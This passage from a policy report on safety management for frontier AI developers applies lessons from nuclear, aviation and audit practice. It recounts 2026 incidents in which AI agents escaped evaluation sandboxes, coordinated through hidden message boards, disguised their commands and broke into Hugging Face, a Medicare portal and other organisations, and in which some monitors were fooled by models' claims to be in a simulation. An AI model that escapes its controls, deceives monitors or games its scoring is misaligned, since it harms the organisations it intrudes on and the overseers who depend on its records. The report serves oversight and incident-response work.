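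OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October, may also affect whether others speak up. One was Tomek Korbak, whose safety case sketch Mylius had analysed. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrible for those who remained. An OpenAI research manager replied in an internal note that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

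The public record does not show who was right. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who remembers them may hesitate to halt an expensive run. A developer can reduce that hesitation by stating in writing that nobody will be punished for stopping a run in good faith, even if the alarm proves false, and by letting staff report a disputed restart order directly to a board committee. It should also specify in advance what information staff may share with outside reviewers, so that engineers do not have to guess during an emergency.

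## Investigating incidents and changing the system

After someone halts a run, the company has to find out what went wrong and change its controls before similar work goes ahead. Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed three times that agents were bypassing their restrictions. They repaired the software involved and restarted the tests, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

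### From a report to a working fix

Feedback begins with reports, many of which should concern **near misses**, events that could have led to a loss but did not. Investigators then look for causes beyond the immediate one. Each corrective action gets an owner and a due date, and somebody checks that it worked.

Suppose that on day 9 of the specimen training run, the log of network connections stops for 40 minutes. The run should halt, but it continues. The backup log shows no forbidden connections, so nobody outside the company has suffered any harm. A useful report might look like this, with invented details:

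| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Immediate cause | The disk that stores the log was full. |
| Deeper causes | The halting software treated an empty log as a quiet network. The drill before the run tested forbidden connections but not a silent log. |
| First action | The log writes an entry every minute, and the run halts if two are missing. Owner: the run's security engineer. Due: before the run restarts. |
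| Second action | Every drill before a run includes a silent log. Owner: the head of research operations. Due: in 14 days. |
| Check | Someone outside the team stops the log without warning on three runs. Each must halt within three minutes. |
| Other work | Eleven other runs use the same log. Their owners get this report today and reply within 24 hours. |

If the investigators had looked no further than the full disk, staff would have cleared it, and the run would still have continued through the next silence. Telling staff to check the disk more often would help a little, but it depends on them remembering.

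Waiting to see whether a fault returns is a slow way to check a repair. If the log used to fail in one run out of ten, it would take 29 clean runs in a row before the chance of seeing that streak with the fault still present fell below 5%. Developers can test the repair the same day by stopping the log on purpose.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work alone and offline. They could install software through an internal package service, and they found ways to use that service to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

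| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop. |
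| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and an intruder had administrator access to it. | Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to the agents, and then to Hugging Face. | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face. |

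By 27 June, responders had worked out that the evaluation, the agents and the message board were connected. Eight days later, the people leading the next response did not understand that agents were cooperating. They treated a compromised service as the problem and repaired it well.

The repair removed the messages but did not change the model. By 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. These agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce that model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

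Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several signals. The company largely accepts this, conceding in its own shorter account that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### The intrusion through the five steps

#### Defining the work

The plan assumed that agents would work separately, each on its own task. But agents discussed tasks on the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the intrusion to be persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. A written scope statement would have listed the persistent model, the very long reasoning time and the possibly unsolvable tasks together, and a reviewer might then have asked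 what the agents would do when they got stuck.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation in July. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

#### Analysing the hazards

OpenAI designed its controls mainly to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and did not account for agents working together through a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Even the most careful analysis of one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this collaboration.

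The new design assumes that an agent may take control of any workload, service or machine. OpenAI also plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally, because the main model in the intrusion was a research prototype that it did not intend to release.

#### Setting the controls

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and relied on it heavily. It had deliberately switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Its monitoring of models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. They were therefore among the company's least protected work, even though they were also among its most hazardous.

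In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI was retesting a known problem, so the result may not apply to new ones. Still, an instruction to stay within bounds might have reduced the danger without spoiling the test. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring to cover such evaluations and is putting high-risk code behind two independent network barriers.

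#### Working within the controls

On 27 June, on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether the agents' behaviour justified a halt. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, after engineers had closed the known way out. OpenAI's account of the restart lists repairs to the package service, but no test of whether agents would look for another way out. DOE's rule for an inadequate safety analysis would have required a contractor to evaluate the safety of the whole situation before lifting its restrictions.

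OpenAI is writing rules that link the severity of a model's behaviour to a required response. It is also specifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Finding every copy of the model also took time. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July it had received reports that all work with that family of models had ended. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint. A register linking each checkpoint to the jobs using it could have shortened the search.

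#### Feeding back

OpenAI had separate procedures for security and safety incidents, but agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either. Security staff could repair a compromised service without asking what the model had learned from compromising it. The company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan and will specify which security, safety and research teams must take part.

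The published plan describes several changes as work in progress and lists no owners or completion dates. OpenAI may keep those details internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether a change is late.

### What outsiders could investigate

METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 long transcripts of agents' work, so they relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

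OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes. The August reports therefore include an independent account of what the agents did, but they do not independently assess how managers responded.

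The agents' motives affect which fixes matter. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were found. Hiding the answers would have done little to stop these agents, so removing impossible tasks might have been more useful, because far fewer agents might then have had a reason to cheat.

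Investigators also have to protect their evidence. METR found that an agent had disguised the command it ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, and OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. An investigator should still compare an agent's transcript with a record the agent cannot access.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its root causes and assess whether the developer's fixes would address them. Such investigations could take weeks or months. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work independently of both the airline and the regulator, and the airline does not choose what period the board may examine. The board does not assign legal blame, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

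### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search.

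The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments. Neither company had noticed, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. This was a failure of scope definition between two organisations, much like the case of the waste drum that Los Alamos packed and the repository received. A short connection test before each evaluation could have exposed the mistake.

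Nuclear engineers would call Anthropic's search an extent-of-condition review, which looks for the same fault in other work. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

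The explanation changed too. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Its later assessment found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no single root cause. The company now says it should not have inferred so confidently what a model believed from what it said. A first report should therefore separate what investigators have established from what they suspect, so that later findings can correct the report.

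On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced several changes. Live monitoring now blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each one.
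- Have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State which systems are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model leaves the stated scope.

Anthropic had acted on smaller warnings before. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, and the company admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A developer can respond well to near misses in one department while another department runs the same risk.

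Anthropic then tested whether its new controls would have caught the incidents. The live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but some new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Corrective actions need this kind of test, because checking only that tasks were completed would have counted those monitors as a success.

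### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records.

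OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the incident on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. Both explanations are believable and suggest that nobody had decided in advance who would notify outsiders, or when.

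| Case | Access | Developer knew | Developer sent notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, compared with three days for Anthropic and less than one for Hugging Face. But detection took longer than notification in every case. Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion, while Kwon agreed that the Medicare access might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

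The company now notifies an affected organisation even if it does not fully understand what happened. KBC reports that the company told the New South Wales government about a later case within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company's review of past work went back to November 2025.

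### What developers must report, and when

California's SB 53 and the EU Code set different deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Shortest deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
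| Other deadlines | 15 days for any other critical safety incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Later reports | None on a fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while the EU's runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The EU's staged reports suit AI incidents well because a developer can send early notice and correct its explanation later, as Anthropic had to.

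SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare access does not obviously fit any of these categories. The Hugging Face intrusion might fit the last, because the agents tried to disguise their actions, but lawyers could dispute this.

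The Medicare access looks more like the cybersecurity breaches in the EU Code, and the 29-day delay is almost six times the Code's limit for reporting a serious one. This does not establish a violation, because the Code may not apply to an unreleased model acting in Australia. Neither set of deadlines covers informing the organisation whose systems the model entered. A developer should set its own limit for that, perhaps 24 hours from the first credible evidence.

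Australia is preparing its own rules on reporting AI incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government review's recommendation that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish its findings. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government has not settled the reporting deadline, and that companies reporting on time should get some protection from penalties. A parliamentary committee also wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

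### Protecting people who report

A pilot who misreads an instruction and corrects the error in time may be the only person who knows about it. The United States encourages pilots to report such errors through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA, which cannot punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names.

The FAA does not use these reports to enforce its rules, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot meets other conditions, such as having a clean record over the past five years.

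The European Union requires aviation workers to report specified events within 72 hours. So that staff can admit errors, it forbids employers to punish them for honest mistakes. This protection, part of an approach known as **just culture**, doesn't cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

AI developers have only part of this. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules protect someone who exposes a serious problem, but not an engineer who admits her own mistake, such as leaving a connection open for an hour. Anthropic has invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", which is encouraging but is not a written guarantee. AI also appears to have no neutral body like NASA to collect near-miss reports from every company.

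Companies also need a reason to report. METR's investigators acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to cooperate would reduce this pressure, because investigators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access.

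Australia's proposed protection for prompt reporting resembles the FAA's waiver, applied to companies. It should protect companies that report honestly and on time, but not excuse the reckless conduct they report. Otherwise a company could take dangerous risks and avoid the consequences by reporting promptly.

### Passing a finding to other projects and companies

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning TWA's. That failure led to the reporting system that NASA runs.

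Software security has such a system. OpenAI told the maker of its package service about the known flaw on 6 July, a day after opening the security incident. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling anyone that its agents had learned to cooperate and get around their restrictions, and the right people inside the company did not find out either.

A finding is useful to more teams if staff describe the general condition as well as the particular fault. A report that the package service had a flaw matters only to people who use that service, but the general condition, that agents can exchange messages through any service they share, applies to almost every training run with tools. The developer can then search its scope statements for work that meets the description and ask each owner to reply by a deadline. If an owner cannot tell whether a run has the problem, the run should pause.

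Owners need to test their answers. METR notes that OpenAI's agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages, so the specimen run's model might be able to pass messages between attempts even though it has read-only access to the approved packages. To check, the owner should ask one agent to leave a note and another to find it. If that works, the result belongs in the run's hazard analysis and in the standard list of hazards that every new run starts from.

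The September escape through DNS shows that a developer can identify a general weakness and still fail to fix it in a particular system. In August, OpenAI had identified shared services as possible routes out of a sandbox and begun restricting them. The DNS server was one of these services, but it was still a way out the following month.

The best evidence that sharing between companies helps is Anthropic's search, which began because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. A general description was enough to prompt the search, even though OpenAI had not yet published its full report and Anthropic's models had got out by a different route. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. From 2027, California will publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, which may help policymakers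 but will reach engineers too late to protect a run already under way.

A useful warning could fit on a page and go out within days. It would describe the work, the condition that made the incident possible, the controls that failed, the early signs and a test that other companies can run. It can leave out the victim's name and any instructions for repeating the attack. The warning helps only if companies check their current work against it, so each recipient should record which projects it checked and what it found.

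## Checking that the system works in practice

A developer could write every document that a safety management system requires, from scope statements to incident reports, and still run its training jobs much as before. Managers who read only the documents would not notice. Someone therefore has to compare the documents with what staff do and report any differences to people who can act on them.

### How DOE verifies a contractor's system

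The US Department of Energy (DOE) checks its contractors' safety management systems in two phases, first reviewing the documents and then the practice. The *Integrated Safety Management Systems (ISMS) Verification Team Leader's Handbook* (1999), which DOE still lists among its ISM resources, describes the process. The DOE manager responsible for approving the contractor's system appoints a team leader, who recruits specialists in subjects such as fire protection and maintenance. For each thing it will check, the team writes down an objective, the criteria for meeting that objective and the evidence it will collect.

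In Phase I, the team reads the contractor's description of its safety system and the procedures for carrying it out, and interviews senior managers. It also checks that the parts of the system are consistent with each other. For example, the controls for a maintenance job must match the hazards identified in the analysis of that job. The team then recommends whether DOE should approve the description.

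In Phase II, the team samples records, interviews staff and watches them work. It checks whether staff follow the approved procedures and whether their work satisfies the five functions and seven principles. Both checks are necessary because staff can follow a bad procedure.

The team also examines DOE's own part in the system. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, the Department of Energy's *River Protection Project Integrated Safety Management System Phase II Verification Report* noted that DOE's local office lacked key organisational documents because of a planned reorganisation, though it could still support the contractor. DOE can also withdraw a pass. In January 2002 the Department of Energy (2002) reported that it had revoked the declaration that its Oak Ridge office had put ISM into effect, and that it planned to verify the office again.

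An assessor could check an AI developer in the same way. Suppose the company has a rule that a training run must halt if its network log stops. In Phase I, she would check that the company's procedures include the rule, assign it an owner, and provide a test for it. In Phase II, she would pick some current runs, compare their actual settings with their scope statements, and ask the engineers on call what they would do if the log stopped. She would then have someone stop a log to see whether the run halts.

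Checking a handful of runs is not enough, just as a few clean runs do not prove that a repair worked. If one run in ten departs from its scope statement, a random sample of five will include no such run 59% of the time. The assessor should also pick the runs herself. In DOE's process, the contractor's representative works with the team leader on the list of people to interview and activities to observe. That may be unavoidable at a site with dangerous equipment, but an assessor at an AI company can draw runs at random from the company's scheduling software.

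### What the Board found after ten years

In January 2006 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent DOE a report, known as TECH-36, on how well ISM worked at seven nuclear weapons sites. R. Bruce Matthews, a Board member, prepared it with help from staff and from DiNunno, by then a former member. The reviewers spent two days at each site, where they typically interviewed five managers and watched three operations. The visits were brief, but they ranged from the most senior managers to the people handling the hazardous materials.

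The reviewers found improvements. Planning had become more formal, crews held briefings before jobs, staff regularly identified hazards, and managers authorised hazardous work before it began. But at some sites, workers and line managers saw ISM as a paperwork exercise imposed from above. When the reviewers asked people how they would have done a job five years earlier, some said they would have done it exactly the same way, without the paperwork.

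Most of the problems were in individual jobs, particularly research and other non-routine work. At some facilities, researchers and workers were operating outside the safety envelope. TECH-36 blames this on senior decision-makers who did not fully understand the work or its hazards, and on rewards for getting the work done. Four of the sites show how differently a system can fall short:

| Site | What worked | What was missing |
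|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories | Skilled staff did most operations safely. | Experts often worked without an approved process. |
| Pantex, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons | Staff planned thoroughly and followed procedures to the letter. | Some operators could not name the hazards or controls, although the plant relied on them to stop work. |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Technicians knew what work they could do and when to stop. | Workers found the planning process cumbersome, and it did not make the necessary controls clear. |
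| Savannah River's tritium operations | Managers spent time with operators every week, and briefings were thorough. | The hazard analysis left out some unusual situations. |

Sandia's experts understood their work but did not always have an approved plan, while some of Pantex's operators followed the plan without understanding it. An assessor who only compared work with procedures would have caught the problem at Sandia but missed the one at Pantex. Assessors at an AI developer should therefore check that the engineers on a run keep to its limits, and also ask them to explain why those limits exist.

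The reviewers also warned that staff were relying too heavily on automated tools for hazard analysis. One interviewee thought such a process could let people "suspend rational thought". A developer that asks a language model to draft its hazard analyses runs the same risk.

The reviewers ranked the production plants well above the laboratories. They attributed this to the plants' more uniform work, contractors with long-established safety cultures, more up-to-date safety analyses and better relations with DOE's local offices. Nevada's test site did as well as the plants even though several laboratories worked there, perhaps because of habits formed during underground nuclear testing. The ranking depends on the reviewers' judgement after short visits, so their reasons are more useful than the exact order.

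Among other changes, they recommended that managers spend more time where the work happens, that organisations agree on who is responsible for the boundaries between them, and that DOE develop a way to evaluate whether ISM was effective. After ten years, such assessments were still uncommon.

### Why the weaknesses lasted

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level* (2012) explains how DOE had verified its sites without fixing these problems. DOE had told the sites to confirm by September 2000 that their systems were in place. Those assessments focused on site-wide arrangements and did not thoroughly examine individual jobs.

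In 2003, workers at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, started a large fire when they cut into a contaminated glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material). Their employer had written the work plan for ordinary gloveboxes, but this one had an unusual design. An auditor who checked only whether the job had a plan would have missed this problem.

In 2005 and 2006, DOE gave its site offices criteria for assessing how contractors planned individual jobs. The offices used the criteria once and wrote improvement plans, but most did not keep using the criteria routinely. Weaknesses that the Board had reported in 2004 were still common in 2012. The Board mainly blamed DOE for having too few formal requirements and for leaving local offices to solve the problem without continued direction from headquarters. DOE responded by committing to three tasks and six subtasks (Domotor,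 2013, *Analysis of ISM Activity-level Work Planning and Control Within DOE*).

The Department of Energy (DOE) has also given its managers more freedom over how often to check. Its 2006 manual required annual reviews of effectiveness. Its current integrated safety management order, approved in 2011, lets the heads of its field offices decide whether and when to verify a contractor's system. When DOE compared itself with five other federal agencies, it found that four of the five prescribed how often evaluations must happen. Discretion lets DOE concentrate on its riskiest sites, but it also lets a busy manager keep postponing a check. An AI developer should set a maximum interval, perhaps a year, and check sooner after incidents or major changes.

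### Whether these systems reduce accidents

DOE's rate of injuries that required time off work fell by more than half over about 12 years, but this may not be good evidence for ISM. TECH-36 points out that the rate before 1990 had been nearly 50% lower than in the early 1990s, so a change in how DOE counted injuries might explain the later fall. The numbers of serious accident investigations, enforcement actions and operational emergencies had not declined, and the reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether the sites had become safer.

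Research on other workplaces is more favourable but weak. In 2007, Lynda Robson and colleagues systematically reviewed research on occupational safety management systems. They found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 met their quality standards and only one was of high quality. The results were mostly positive, though some studies found no effect, and none found harm. Even so, the reviewers thought there was not enough evidence to recommend for or against the systems.

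Matthew Thomas's 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which covered aviation and other high-risk industries, also found only a few good empirical evaluations of safety management systems. The evidence suggested that these systems could improve safety, but it did not clearly show which parts of a system were responsible.

Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a safety management system works. If a company averages one serious accident every ten years and a system halves that rate, its chance of going five years without one rises only from about 61% to 78%. A clean five-year record could therefore be due to a good system or to luck. Comparing companies with and without a system is also difficult, because those that choose to adopt one may already care more about safety.

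This evidence justifies adopting a safety management system as a precaution, but not treating the system as proof of safety. It is also a reason to check individual controls, because an assessor can test in an afternoon whether a run halts on command, without waiting ten years for accident figures.

### Who checks inside the company

Large companies in industries such as banking usually divide checking among four groups. The table shows how that division might work at an AI developer.

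| Group | What it checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Line managers | Whether their own runs stay within their limits | They want the runs to finish. |
| Risk function | Whether teams analyse hazards well and choose adequate controls | It may start making the teams' decisions for them, and then have to judge its own work. |
| Internal audit | Whether managers and risk staff do what the company's rules require | Its auditors may not understand the technology. |
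| Board of directors | Whether executives are dealing with serious problems | It may see only what executives choose to report. |

A temporary exception might let one training run connect to an outside server. The run's owner approves it, records the reason and sets an expiry date. Risk staff review all exceptions across the company and might notice that ten runs now depend on the same server. Internal auditors pick some expired exceptions and check that the connections no longer work. The board learns how many exceptions are overdue and who is responsible for them.

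The head of internal audit should report to a board committee, and her job and pay should not depend on the executives she audits. The line manager remains responsible even with the other groups in place, because otherwise the company would recreate the split that DiNunno criticised.

Auditors should examine senior people's decisions as well as engineers' actions. TECH-36 borrows the idea of **latent errors**, which are mistakes by managers, designers or analysts that can go unnoticed until they contribute to an accident. Its reviewers found that sites often held operators accountable for their errors, but the reviewers found no process for holding people accountable when they wrote unworkable procedures or gave a project too little money to do its work safely. At an AI developer, auditors might blame an engineer for answering an alert late without asking who decided that one person should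 cover 40 runs.

From November 2006, the Department of Energy's chief health, safety and security officer had to report to the Secretary every year on how fully integrated safety management (ISM) had been put into effect across the department (Department of Energy, 2008). An AI company's board needs a similar report, but more often, because a developer may train several new models in a year.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

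All four groups work for the company, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits in which independent experts get secure access to confidential information. The auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including internal deployment and how managers make safety decisions, rather than one model at a time.

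The proposal grades audits by four assurance levels, from level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level 4, where they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

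Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. The proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It would also create an "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. These protections are sensible, though several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain business if audits became common.

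An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of areas such as governance with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

An evaluator who works inside the company could notice such changes as they happen. They could watch a team respond to an alert, or hear an engineer object to restarting a run. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the July intrusion was over. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to accept them, and an Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended a similar arrangement.

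But people who spend every day with a team may come to share its assumptions. David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues in the Los Angeles Times that Amodei's proposal lacks the independence it needs. The evaluators' terms need to let them open records without asking the team they are examining, attend meetings where managers decide whether to restart work, and report a serious danger to somebody outside the company. The company should not be able to end their contract because it dislikes a finding.

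Laws can make outside checks harder to avoid. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

A company with a vague framework will easily pass even a compulsory audit if the auditor checks only whether the company followed that framework. The auditor also has to judge whether the framework is adequate, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

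### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that one company's bad performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. INPO sends teams that include experts from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry, and discuss their findings and an overall grade with the operating company's chief executive. INPO keeps the results largely confidential. A separate government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets binding rules and can shut a reactor down.

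Victor, who sits on INPO's independent advisory board, wants AI companies to build something similar. He argues that the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He also credits INPO with keeping learning separate from punishment. In his view, it has made the nuclear industry safer and more profitable over nearly five decades. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a broader study of aviation and nuclear power, likewise concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important role in governing frontier AI.

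The nuclear industry's approach would be harder to copy in AI. Nuclear companies could share their methods fairly freely because most of them sold electricity in different regions. AI developers compete directly, and Victor accepts that few will want to lend their key staff or risk exposing their secrets. He suggests hiring engineers who care about keeping AI under control and paying them well enough to stay. That would solve part of the problem, but engineers who no longer work at a developer may lose touch with its methods.

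Peer review also works better when companies fear government intervention. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in if the industry fails. Without that threat, a developer that disliked a review could leave the scheme. He would start with a small group of large companies working in the United States and expand later, but he concedes that competition makes any scheme vulnerable to firms that refuse to join.

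Peer review does not catch everything either. In 2002, workers discovered deep corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, even though INPO and the federal regulator had both been inspecting American plants for more than 20 years. Because INPO's findings are mostly confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether a particular plant has acted on them.

AI companies should probably try peer review in addition to audits and law. They could start with work that reveals few secrets. For example, two engineers from one company could watch another company's emergency drill, time how long it takes to stop a run, and question the people on call, without seeing the model's weights or training data.

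### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for original records and choose the dates herself, since a summary can hide the cases that matter most. These six would be a good start:

| Record | What to look for | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alert-to-action times | The time from the first forbidden action until the last sandbox stops, for every serious alert | The company reports only an average, or stops the clock when somebody acknowledges the alert. |
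| Exceptions to safety rules | The age, owner, reason and expiry date of each one | "Temporary" exceptions have outlasted the runs they were for, and nobody remembers the reason. |
| Corrective actions | How many are overdue, and how often their due dates have moved | Staff close an action when they have written a fix, before anybody tests it. |
| Work refused or stopped | Who stopped it, why, and who allowed it to restart | Nobody has stopped anything for months, or only senior executives ever do. |
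| Changes to runs | Differences between each run's scope statement and its real settings | Settings change every week, but no run ever goes back for review. |
| Near-miss reports | The number of reports compared with the amount of work | Reports fall as the work grows, or they all come from one team. |

Averages can be especially misleading. Suppose a company handles nine serious alerts in ten minutes each and the tenth in 2 hours and 44 minutes, which is how long OpenAI's run continued after its first outside contact in September. The average is about 25 minutes (254 ÷ 10), which would meet a 30-minute target. The assessor should therefore ask for the slowest case and find out what went wrong.

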